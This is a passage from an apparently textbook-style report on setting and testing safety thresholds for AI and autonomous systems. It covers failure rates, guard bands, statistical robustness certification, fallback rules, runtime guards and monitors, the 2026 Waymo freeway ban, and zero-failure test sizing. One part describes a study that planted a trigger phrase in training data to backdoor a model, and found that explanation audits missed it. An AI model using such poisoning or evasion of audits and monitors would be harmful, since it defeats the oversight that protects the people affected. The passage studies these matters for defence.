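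How safe is safe enough depends heavily on the society concerned, according to Rueß and Burton (2022) in *Safe AI*. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compare the decision to setting a road speed limit. Drivers who keep to the limit still have accidents, which society accepts for the sake of mobility. Measuring cars could not determine the right limit. Levy and Perl want a public authority to state the acceptable failure rate in advance and record its reasons, so that the people affected can contest it. They add that no major jurisdiction has yet done this for AI, and that tasks such as emergency triage have no accident record to start from. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, took decades of expert deliberation.

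Publishing performance figures can encourage people to evade them. An authority under pressure can announce a very strict rate but apply it only to a narrow set of conditions, or define failure so that few events count. Developers can also train a system to score well on the published measure. Rabanser and colleagues warn that improving a reliability score without removing the underlying faults creates a false sense of security.

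The four bases work better together. A public decision can set the total, a budget can divide it, and a comparison can show whether the result is worse than what people already live with. Grading covers the times when full performance is impossible. For the robot, the hospital and whoever regulates it should choose the 1 in 1,000 figure, because the manufacturer gains from a looser one and is not exposed to the risk in the corridors.

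### Kinds of variation

The right threshold for behaviour that varies depends on where the variation comes from. The University of York's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* distinguishes random failures, such as a component wearing out, from systematic ones, such as a design error. Repeating a test measures random variation well, but a design error may give the same wrong result every time.

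The simplest variation is between repeated runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the settings allowed it. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Scores stayed low even for recent models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Because the score treats reliable failure as perfect consistency, a specification also needs a measure of success. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting how often all of *k* repeated trials succeed. If each run independently has a 90%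 chance of success, five runs will all succeed only 59% of the time.

Copies of a product also differ. Two robots from the same production line have slightly different brakes and wheels, and a fleet average can hide a bad one. If one robot in a fleet of 50 equally busy robots missed 1 stop in 25 and the rest missed none, the fleet would still average less than 1 miss in 1,000. The criterion therefore has to hold for each robot. Copies of software, however, may be too similar. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so using one copy to check another adds less safety than it seems to.

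A third kind of variation comes from small changes in the input that leave the task the same. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction five ways. Most models performed well when their tools failed, but many were sensitive to rewording, and the latest models were only modestly better. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5–20% of cases after minor formatting changes. Glare and scratches on the lens cause the same problem for the robot's camera.

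Finally, performance changes over time and between versions. Pan and colleagues hold that any change to a model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate earlier evidence, and call for retesting whatever the change affects. Trends can also be hard to detect. They analysed how often test cars in California left automated mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the monthly counts varied more than expected under the standard model. Allowing for that raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

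### Ways to limit variation

A specification can limit variation with five kinds of statement.

| Limit | Definition | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bound | A value that behaviour may never exceed | No stop longer than 0.8 m plus a fixed margin |
| Failure rate | The greatest share of occasions on which behaviour may be unacceptable | At most 1 stop in 1,000 longer than 0.8 m |
| Quantile | A limit on the value within which a stated share of occasions fall | 99.9% of stops no longer than 0.8 m |
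| Tolerance interval | A range, calculated from a sample, that contains at least a stated share of all cases with a stated confidence | 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of stops are no longer than 0.8 m |
| Consistency under perturbation | The smallest acceptable probability that a decision stays the same when the input changes slightly | The robot still detects a person in a stated share of images with added glare |

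No number of tests can establish a hard bound, because the next stop may exceed it. A hard bound requires a physical constraint, such as a mechanical speed limiter, or a proof. The failure rate and the quantile in the table express the same requirement. The quantile is often more informative for reporting results, because a 99.9th percentile of 0.79 m shows how close the system is to the limit. Unlike a hard bound, neither the failure rate nor the quantile limits how far the worst stops overrun.

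A tolerance interval adds a confidence level to the quantile. ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data* gives one method for measurements that follow a normal distribution and another that assumes only that the distribution is continuous. The second method needs far more data for a requirement as strict as 99.9%. The term can confuse readers because in product inspection "tolerance interval" means the range of permitted values.

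A system can be consistent under perturbation, as it can be between runs, because it fails every time. A camera system that never detects people in dark clothing, for example, is perfectly stable. Some measures of consistency under perturbation can also hide changes in which tasks succeed. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, so the ratio would still be 1 if rewording turned ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes.

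### The robot's braking distances

Suppose the robot's braking distances are normally distributed in each context. At 1.0 m/s on a dry floor, the mean is 0.60 m and the standard deviation is 0.05 m. The limit of 0.8 m is four standard deviations above the mean, so only about 1 stop in 32,000 exceeds it. On a wet floor at the same speed, the mean is 0.90 m and the standard deviation is 0.10 m. The limit is then one standard deviation below the mean, so about 84% of stops exceed it.

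With constant braking force, braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed. Slowing to 0.8 m/s multiplies distances by 0.8², or 0.64. If the spread comes from differences in grip, it shrinks by the same factor, giving a mean of about 0.576 m and a standard deviation of about 0.064 m. The number of standard deviations between the mean and the limit is

*z* = (0.8 − 0.576) / 0.064 = 3.5,

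and about 1 stop in 4,300 lies beyond that point. The criterion of 1 in 1,000 has now produced a speed limit for wet floors. Any delay before the brakes act would change the result, because the distance covered during the delay is proportional to speed, not to its square.

The calculation also treats the mean and standard deviation as known. If engineers had estimated them from 30 test stops, the tolerance interval method for normally distributed data would place the upper limit about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.83 m, so they could not claim with 95% confidence that 99.9% of stops are short enough. With 200 stops and the same estimates, the upper limit would be 0.79 m, and they could make that claim.

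More data of the same kind will not correct a wrong assumption about the curve's far end. Suppose cleaners leave detergent at 1 wet stop in 400, and the robot overruns on half of those. Detergent alone would then cause 1 miss in 800 wet stops, and a test of 30 stops would probably include no detergent. The bell curve summarizes ordinary stops well, but the requirement concerns the unusual ones. The specification should therefore treat stops on detergent as a separate context, or at least require separate tests for them.

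### Measurement error and guard bands

The instrument that measures the distance has errors too. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international measurement organisations, explains how to allow for them. Under "simple acceptance", the tester passes anything whose measured value is within the limit, so the chance of a wrong decision near the limit can be as high as 50%. Under "guarded acceptance", the tester moves the pass mark inside the limit by a margin called a guard band. This is commonly 2*u* wide, where *u* is the standard uncertainty, the standard deviation that describes the doubt about the true value. If that doubt follows a normal distribution, an item that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit.

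A guard band causes some good items to fail. Moving the pass mark the other way protects the party under test. In the guide's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h, they should act only on readings of about 107 km/h or more. For a safety requirement such as the robot's, measurement uncertainty should count against the machine.

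If the standard uncertainty of the robot's measured distances is 0.025 m, the guard band is 0.05 m and the pass mark becomes 0.75 m.

| Floor and speed | Mean and standard deviation | Stops over 0.8 m | Stops over 0.75 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 1.0 m/s | 0.60 m, 0.05 m | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 |
| Wet, 1.0 m/s | 0.90 m, 0.10 m | 84% | 93% |
| Wet, 0.8 m/s | 0.576 m, 0.064 m | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 300 |
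| Wet, 0.78 m/s | 0.548 m, 0.061 m | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 2,300 |

At 0.8 m/s on a wet floor, about 1 stop in 300 now misses the pass mark, so the speed must fall again, to 0.78 m/s. The robot also narrowly fails on the dry floor at 1.0 m/s, where slowing to 0.99 m/s would be enough. Alternatively, a better instrument that halved the measurement uncertainty would move the pass mark to 0.775 m. The robot would then meet the criterion at both original speeds, though only just at 0.8 m/s on the wet floor.

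This use of a guard band is cautious, and it makes most sense if the instrument might read low by the same amount every time. If its errors vary randomly from stop to stop, they have already widened the measured spread, so tightening the limit as well counts part of the error twice. Engineers should find out which kind of error they have before reducing speed to allow for it.

### The "Bounding the Black Box" framework

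In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a certification test for neural networks that combines a public threshold, small changes to the input and a statistical bound. They argue that AI laws require risk to be acceptable without defining acceptable risk numerically or specifying how to verify it.

In their procedure, a competent authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability *δ* and a perturbation domain *ε*. The domain is the range of small changes, such as sensor noise or different phrasing, under which the system's response must stay stable. Their *δ* corresponds to the permitted rate *ε*(*c*) in a context-based specification, and their *ε* to part of the context. The developer then estimates an upper bound on the true failure rate from samples, and the system passes only if that bound is at most *δ*. The test needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outside body can repeat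 it after an update.

Levy and Perl did not invent the statistical tools. The first, RoMA, works on one input at a time:

1. Take an input, such as an image, and generate many randomly altered copies within *ε*.
2. Record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label for each copy.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If not, rescale them with a standard transformation and test again.
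4. If they now fit, calculate the probability that a score exceeds a chosen threshold. If they still don't, report failure.

The last calculation is also used for the robot's brakes. In an example from Levy and Katz, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gave the network a robustness of about 96% around that image. Levy and Katz also call this threshold *δ*, but in RoMA it is a level of confidence rather than the probability of failure that *δ* stands for in the authority's decision.

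The second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs from one category and adds a margin for sampling error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent values between fixed limits. For *n* values between 0 and 1, the true average failure rate is, with confidence 1 − *α*, no greater than

*P̂* + √(ln(1/*α*) / 2*n*),

where *P̂* is the average in the sample. For several kinds of disturbance, Levy and Perl add up the failure rates, each weighted by how often the disturbance occurs, and compare the total with *δ*. This is a risk budget, so each disturbance also needs a limit of its own.

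The experimental support comes from earlier papers. Levy and Katz applied RoMA to a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. A randomly altered picture of a cat had a 2.9% probability of being confidently misclassified, compared with 0.6% for a truck. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images gave normally distributed scores without rescaling, but with rescaling the method produced a result for about 90% of them. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested another network on 100 images per category and found average robustness between 99.52% and 99.91%, with an error margin of 5 percentage points.

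In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with an exact method on six small artificial networks, and the results agreed to within 1 percentage point. They could not make the comparison on networks for aircraft collision avoidance because the exact method had not finished after 24 hours. They also tested two versions of a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. When they simulated typing errors, the scores failed the test for normality even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were still close to the exact figures of 94.61% and 93.84%, which they obtained by trying every possible one-letter error.

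These results show that RoMA can estimate fairly common failures, but they offer little support for Levy and Perl's main example, an automatic emergency braking system with a *δ* of one in a billion per hour. In the six artificial networks, between about 10% and 95% of altered inputs caused violations, and an error of 1 percentage point is ten million times the proposed limit. For the braking system, Levy and Perl divide the risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise and describe how a test would proceed, but they report no measured failure rates. They call the example a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work, so their claim that it validates the method under industrially realistic conditions is too strong.

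Hoeffding's inequality requires very large samples to verify such low failure rates. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, even if none of them fails. For the robot's rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take 2.3 million stops, whereas a test that counts failures needs only a few thousand. In the gRoMA experiment, 100 images were enough for a 5-point margin only because the researchers assumed that scores stay within five standard deviations of their average. Without that assumption, using the full range from 0 to 1, the inequality would have allowed up to a 61% chance that the true failure rate was more than 5 points above the estimate.

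The units also differ, since RoMA gives a probability per altered input and the aviation limit is a rate per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, and to convert between the two, someone has to decide how many misclassified pictures in a row amount to a failure to brake. gRoMA also examines only inputs that the network classifies correctly before alteration. The network in the 2023 experiment misclassified 6.3% of its ordinary test images, and its robustness scores exclude those errors, so a certificate would have to count them separately.

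Levy and Perl also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of inputs where the network fails badly, that the certificate covers neither deliberate attacks nor fairness, and that a badly chosen *ε* can leave out the real hazards. When scores are not normally distributed, they suggest narrowing *ε* until they are and clearly recording what remains uncertified. That is honest if everyone reads the record, but it means choosing test conditions to suit the tool, when they should be chosen based on the hazards.

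Their separation of the two stages is useful even without RoMA. An authority could publish a tolerable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies, and developers could use any sound statistical method to show that they meet it. Such a certificate does not cover conditions beyond *ε*, so Levy and Perl pair it with a monitor that checks for conditions outside the certified range and triggers a manoeuvre to minimise the risk.

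## Behaviour at and beyond the limits

The robot's speed limits, 1.0 m/s on dry floors and about 0.8 m/s on wet ones, protect people only if the robot slows down when the floor goes from dry to wet. They don't protect people on a wet ramp or in a fire evacuation, which none of the six contexts covers. The specification therefore needs rules for switching between contexts and a fallback for situations outside all of them.

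### The parts of a fallback rule

A complete rule has five parts, shown here for the ramp that the hospital excludes when it is wet.

| Part of the rule | Example for the wet ramp |
|---|---|
| How the system detects the exit | A tilt reading together with a wet-floor reading |
| How quickly it must respond | Within a stated distance of the ramp's edge |
| Which reduced service it may offer | No deliveries, only creeping back to level floor |
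| Which state counts as safe | Standing still on level floor, clear of doors, with a porter on the way |
| Who may resume normal operation | The porter |

The response time can determine the design. Suppose the robot can detect water only under its own wheels and takes half a second to react. At 1.0 m/s, it covers 0.5 m of wet floor before slowing. If the wet stretch is 20 m long and people are equally likely to step out anywhere along it, 2.5% of the stops there happen before the robot has reacted. About 84% of those exceed the limit, which gives a miss rate of roughly 2%, twenty times the permitted rate. To comply, the robot would have to react in about 0.02 seconds. A sensor that detects water a metre ahead would let it slow down before reaching the water.

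Engineers in driving automation call the safe state a minimal risk condition. For a car, this usually means standing still where other traffic is unlikely to hit it. But a robot that can safely stop in a wide corridor may be dangerous if it stops in front of a fire exit. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. The specification should therefore define a safe state for each kind of place, and a second choice in case the robot cannot reach the first.

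The rule for resuming normal speed matters because readings can alternate between wet and dry at the edge of a puddle. The robot could wait for dry readings over a stated distance before speeding up. After a brake fault, a technician should clear the robot to resume, because it would otherwise have to rely on the failed equipment to confirm that the fault was gone.

### Leaving the domain and failing inside it

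If a robot overruns on an ordinary dry floor, it has failed inside its domain, and the overrun counts against the permitted 1 in 1,000. A robot that encounters smoke has left its domain, even if nothing in it is broken. The test is then whether the fallback worked, so the fallback needs its own acceptance criterion, such as the share of exits from the domain that end in a safe state in time.

Worn brakes can take the robot out of its domain even on an ordinary floor, because the robot's condition is part of the context. A wet floor that the sensor misses is still inside the domain, because the specification covers wet floors. In that case, the robot has failed, even though its software correctly applied the speed limit for the context it had recorded.

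Whether a system failed inside its domain or left it affects who has to answer for an accident. A developer who may redraw the domain afterwards can reclassify every serious failure as an exit, so the domain has to be fixed in advance, in terms an outsider can check against the logs. The hospital should also count exits, because a robot that never fails but stops ten times a day has a domain too narrow for the building.

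### When the sensor misses a wet floor

Suppose the robot now has a forward-looking sensor that misses 1 wet stop in 50. At those stops it is still travelling at 1.0 m/s, and about 84% of them exceed 0.8 m. The missed detections alone give a miss rate on wet floors of

0.02 × 0.84 ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7%, against an allowed 0.1%. Stops at the correct speed of 0.8 m/s add only about 0.02 percentage points.

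If *q* is the share of wet stops at which the sensor fails, the robot complies only if

0.84*q* + 0.00023(1 − *q*) ≤ 0.001,

so *q* can be at most about 1 in 1,100. Slowing further, to 0.78 m/s, relaxes this only to about 1 in 860. Better brakes at low speed would hardly help either, because nearly all the misses come from stops at which the robot never slowed down.

With 10% of stops on wet floors, the overall miss rate is about 0.17%, so this fault also breaks the overall limit. In a hospital with half as many wet stops, the rate would be about 0.09% and the robot would meet that limit.

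A second sensor would solve the problem if it caught at least 95.5% of the wet floors that the first one missed. Two sensors that each miss 1 in 50 would achieve that if their failures were independent, but both might miss a thin film of clear water. Driving at 0.8 m/s everywhere would be simpler. Journeys would take up to a quarter longer, but the braking limit would no longer depend on detecting water. A hospital that can accept the delay should probably choose this.

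### Independent guards and micro-ODDs

The slower robot is safer because its safety depends on fewer things. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same principle to systems that use machine learning. Their "guard" is a component that checks the rest of the system during operation and overrides it if a check fails. They want the final guard to be conventionally engineered because nobody understands a large neural network well enough to verify it by traditional methods.

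The easiest case given is a drone that must stay within a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect the boundary and an ordinary guidance system can turn the drone back, whatever the AI outputs. Designers can sometimes change a product to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

Cars in traffic are harder to guard, because the guard has to locate other road users. If it uses the car's own AI perception, it cannot protect a pedestrian whom the perception misses. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the fatal 2018 collision in Arizona between an Uber test car and a woman walking a bicycle. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never established her path.

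A guard with its own radar and emergency brakes avoids this dependence, but it brakes abruptly and protects only against forward collisions. Nuclear plants have a similar problem, because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. One system runs the plant, a second keeps it within a safe envelope, and a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system has to provide the full safety guarantee, and the second system reduces how often the plant has to shut down. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest an AI-based safety system that deals smoothly with most dangers, backed by a simple guard. They warn against assuming that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together only once in 100 million, because some situations are hard for both.

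One simple guard may not suit every situation, so they also propose micro-ODDs, domains small enough for a specialised guard to cover. In traffic, the guard could combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it could use cameras that look further ahead, interpret their images without AI, and control the car's speed. A detector would recognise the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard.

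This architecture remains a proposal. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the detector needs assurance of its own but expect its task to be rather simple. The robot's wet-floor sensor is a detector of this kind. It only has to choose between two speed limits, yet it causes nearly all the misses in the illustration. A trial of micro-ODDs should therefore start by measuring how often the detector selects the wrong micro-ODD.

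### Assumptions and guarantees

When safety depends on several components, engineers can write a contract for each. The contract states an assumption about what the component receives and a guarantee about what it delivers if the assumption holds. In assume-guarantee reasoning, one component's guarantee serves as the next component's assumption.

The robot's brakes have such a contract. If the robot's speed on a wet floor is at most 0.8 m/s, no more than 1 stop in 4,300 exceeds the limit. The sensor and speed controller keep the speed within 0.8 m/s at 98% of wet stops. A contract guarantees nothing when its assumption fails, so the chain guarantees only that about 98.0% of wet stops are acceptable. The actual figure is 98.3%, because some stops from above 0.8 m/s are also short enough.

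The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes three layers of contracts for agents controlled by language models. Its example is a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest.

1. The user layer checks the plan against the instructions, policies and ethical rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or crosses a bathroom with the cameras on.
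2. The operational layer estimates the state of the building and decides whether the robot is inside its ODD. It also sets the permitted actions and how long the robot may continue before the next check. In the example, it blocks Room 15 because of a clinical procedure and limits speed in a dim corridor. If conditions leave the ODD, it restricts the plan, hands over to a person or brings the robot to a minimal risk condition.
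3. The functional layer controls movement continuously. It halts the robot when a resident enters the corridor, and reports upwards when someone has moved the furniture in Room 18.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are the minimum because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. A check of the written plan, for example, cannot reveal that a corridor is dark. This is a good reason to check at three stages but a weaker reason to use three separate components, since Bensalem and colleagues treat any single component that does all three jobs as implicitly containing the layers.

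If *p*ᵤ, *p*ₒ and *p*f are the probabilities that each layer meets its guarantee, all three do so with probability at least

*p*ᵤ + *p*ₒ + *p*f − 2,

however their failures are related. Three layers at 99% therefore give at least 97%. Bensalem and colleagues also give a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together. It is not a valid lower bound, because it omits the correction for all three failing at once. If a single fault disabled every layer 1% of the time and nothing else ever went wrong, the formula would give 100% when the true figure is 99%. Such shared faults are plausible when the layers use the same language model, a risk that they themselves discuss.

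Nobody has tested the architecture as a whole. Its probabilities would have to be estimated from operating records, but each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so standard methods for independent samples do not apply. Changing the language model would require new estimates. The contracts also cover only safety, so a robot that blocked every plan would satisfy them.

A plan can be physically safe and still be wrong. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check for such plans in search-and-rescue drones. When a drone photographs a clue, such as a pair of broken glasses, a language model proposes where to search next. A separate model of how lost people move estimates the chance of finding the person there, and a second test estimates the time and battery power needed.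 Proposals that fail go to a human operator. This design is further along than the three-layer one because its developers implemented it and evaluated it on decisions from a series of search missions.

### The competence envelope

A fallback also needs a way to detect that a machine-learning model has become unreliable, ideally before anyone knows the correct answers. For this purpose, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, define a "competence envelope" as the region of operating conditions in which a model's predictions are reliable and the explanations of those predictions are faithful and stable. They consider stress from data drift, too little data, contaminated data and limited computing resources.

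Their theorem concerns two models that are identical except that the second also responds to an input *v*, which is zero throughout the certification data. Both give the same output in every test, so no measure of accuracy or confidence based on those tests can distinguish them. When *v* is nonzero in use, the models behave differently. In a constructed example, the gap in accuracy reached 41 percentage points (82% against 41%).

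The theorem is sound but narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only what tests can reveal before conditions change. One possible remedy is to inspect the model's internal workings. Another is to monitor for unfamiliar inputs during operation, which Shakhovska and colleagues agree lies outside the theorem. Testers who think of *v*, which in the hospital could be detergent on the floor, can also activate it deliberately.

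Most of the experiments used a task with little bearing on safety, predicting which Telegram messages and Reddit posts would attract the most forwarding or engagement. To measure reliability, the researchers had the model give a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. On Telegram, the share of sets that included the right answer fell from 93% in January 2026 to 82% in May as the messages changed. Cutting the training data hardly affected this share but made the explanations unstable. Their distance from a reference profile rose from 0.13 with 4,000 training examples to 0.33 with 300, well past the limit of 0.20. Each measure detected a problem that the other missed, and the pattern recurred on Reddit and in several other types of model. The effects of combined stresses on prediction errors roughly added up, although the researchers had expected the stresses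 to amplify each other's effects.

The results on deliberate attacks are less convincing. The researchers planted a rare phrase in some of the Telegram training messages, so that adding it to any message would make the model predict wide forwarding. At full strength the attack worked on 88% of messages, while measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. The explanation measure rose only from 0.10 to 0.18, still within the 0.20 limit from the other experiments, so a certificate with that limit would have remained valid. In a similar attack on a language model, the explanation audit found nothing, because the clean test inputs never contained the trigger.

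The most useful result for fallback is a monitor that works without knowing the correct answers. It combines drift in the inputs, stability of the explanations and the model's uncertainty into one score. The score broadly tracked the true error over time, with rank correlations of 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit, although each correlation was calculated over only a handful of months or years. The researchers then let the model decline the inputs with the highest scores.

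| Share of inputs answered | Error on Telegram | Error on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 32% |
| 70% | 23% | 27% |
| 50% | 19% | 23% |

Even after declining half the inputs, the model got about one in five of the rest wrong, so abstaining did not make its answers safe to rely on.

The monitor did better in systems with several input channels. When the researchers degraded the text channel on Reddit, weighting each channel by its monitor reading gave an error of 31%. Weighting each by its own confidence gave 45%, no better than simple averaging, because the degraded channel's confidence stayed high. The same could happen to a robot with a scratched camera lens. Shakhovska and colleagues also propose a series of fallbacks, from the full model to a smaller one, then to a simple interpretable model and finally to fixed rules.

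### Waymo and freeway closures

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, had repeated trouble with freeway construction closures in 2026. It paused freeway rides in several cities in May. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars after its taxis had entered highway work zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The software had reportedly failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Waymo later resumed freeway service.

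On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Kelety (2026) reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had banned the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", effective 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets as well, but kept operating on city streets. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

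Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles.

The record and the DMV's finding can both be correct. The crash comparison is an average, like the robot's overall miss rate, and closures make up a small part of the driving it covers. It also counts injuries, so entering a closure without hurting anyone doesn't change the figure, however close the car came to a worker. A criterion for closures would instead limit the share of active closures that the cars enter. Measuring that share requires knowing how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered, and comparing the cars with people requires the same figures for human drivers.

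The cars left their domain if Waymo's ODD excluded active work zones, and failed inside it otherwise. Either way, they needed to recognise the closure, much as the robot needs to recognise a wet floor. The ban acts as a fallback for the whole fleet by removing one part of the domain while service continues elsewhere.

In California, the DMV decides whether Waymo may resume normal operation. The DMV said that the November entries happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Before freeway rides resume, Waymo must give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. More safe miles on open roads would not provide that evidence.

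## Testing the system and arguing that it complies

The robot's specification now has six contexts, a limit on misses in each, and a fallback for everything else. A hospital still needs to know whether a particular robot meets it. The University of York's *System-level verification* sets the general aim of providing evidence that the whole system's behaviour satisfies its safety requirements. Most of that evidence comes from tests on real hardware or in simulation, and some can come from mathematical proof. An argument then connects the evidence to a claim that a regulator can accept or reject.

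### From the specification to a test plan

The work has five steps:

1. Assign a test to each acceptance criterion, and define what counts as one trial and one failure.
2. Choose the contexts to test and the combinations of other conditions to include in each.
3. Calculate the number of trials from the limit and the confidence required.
4. Freeze the design, run the trials, and record the context, the software version and the type of every failure.
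5. Report coverage and results separately.

For the braking criterion, a trial is one stop after a dummy steps out, and a failure is a stop longer than the limit. The fallback needs separate trials, where testers send the robot onto the wet ramp and check whether it reaches a safe state in time. For a hard bound on speed, testers inspect the limiter instead of running trials.

The second step can become unmanageable. With lighting and slope added, the hospital had 54 combinations of conditions. Instead of testing every combination, software testers often cover every pair of values at least once, which here takes only nine combinations. This is an efficient way to find faults that depend on two conditions, but it can miss a fault that occurs only when dim light, a crowd and a wet floor are combined.

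Freezing the design matters because a developer can otherwise tune the system to its own test. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) consider software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. They set the software's age threshold just above the highest estimate for any under-18 in the test set, so that it catches them all, and then count how many adults would have to show identification. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make the software look more reliable than it is. If the robot's engineers lower its speed after seeing the misses, they need to test it on a new set of stops.

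Records should distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre, and that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They show that a log that does not separate these failures can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Judging an intervention is also difficult. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

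Coverage measures how much of the specification has been tested, not how well the system performed. A robot that stops perfectly 3,000 times in each dry context but is never tested on wet floors has a pass rate of 100% and a coverage of three contexts out of six. A robot that fails in all six contexts can have full coverage. If the two figures were combined into one score, the hospital could not tell which of these robots it was buying. A context should count as covered only when it has received its planned number of trials, since otherwise a single stop on a wet floor would be enough. In a review of 112 studies, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* found that many safety cases do not specify the coverage of their evidence, or how recent and independent it is.

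### The zero-failure formula

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence chooses *n* so that a system exactly at the limit would get through without a failure at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

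*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

This is 299 trials for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for the robot's limit of 0.1%. The number is about 3/*p* when *p* is small, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Epidemiologists call this the rule of three. According to *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017), the same kind of test is standard for disease control in animal facilities.

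The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a passing robot complies, which also depends on how good robots of this kind usually are. The formula needs 3,000 stops because it uses only the count of failures and doesn't assume how braking distances are distributed. When engineers assumed that the distances follow a bell curve, 200 stops were enough to support the same claim.

A zero-failure test can fail a good system. At 0.8 m/s on a wet floor, the robot misses about 1 stop in 4,300, well inside the limit, but it has only a 50% chance of completing 2,995 stops without a miss. At 0.78 m/s, that chance rises to 95%. The tester could instead allow one miss in about 4,740 stops, which gives the same protection against passing a bad robot and raises the chance of passing at 0.8 m/s to 70%. The tester must fix the number of permitted misses beforehand, because adding stops until the figures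 look acceptable reduces the confidence below 95%. Wiesbrock gives a formula for tests that limit the chances of both failing a good robot and passing a bad one. If both chances are to be 5% and the robot's true miss rate is half the limit, the test requires about 31,500 stops.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If 3,000 wet stops take place on 30 freshly mopped floors, and the outcome depends mainly on how much water the cleaner left, the tester has closer to 30 independent observations. Spreading the stops over different days, floors and robots helps. Salako and Muhammad accept that for successive decisions by one system, independence is "only approximate, at best". *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to calculate how much confidence is justified when independence is in doubt. One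 of its examples is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, for which assessors used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Even if the tests are independent, reaching 99% confidence in that figure requires about 46,000 tests without a failure.

### Sampling by use, by context or by search

Testers can draw trials according to the operational profile, run the same number of trials in each context, or search for failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) defines operational testing as testing in which each case has the same probability of appearing as it has in real use. If the robot makes 3,000 stops chosen this way and never misses, the results support the following bounds.

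| Context | Stops | Upper bound on miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, dry | 1,500 | 0.20% |
| Busy, dry | 900 | 0.33% |
| Crowded, dry | 300 | 0.99% |
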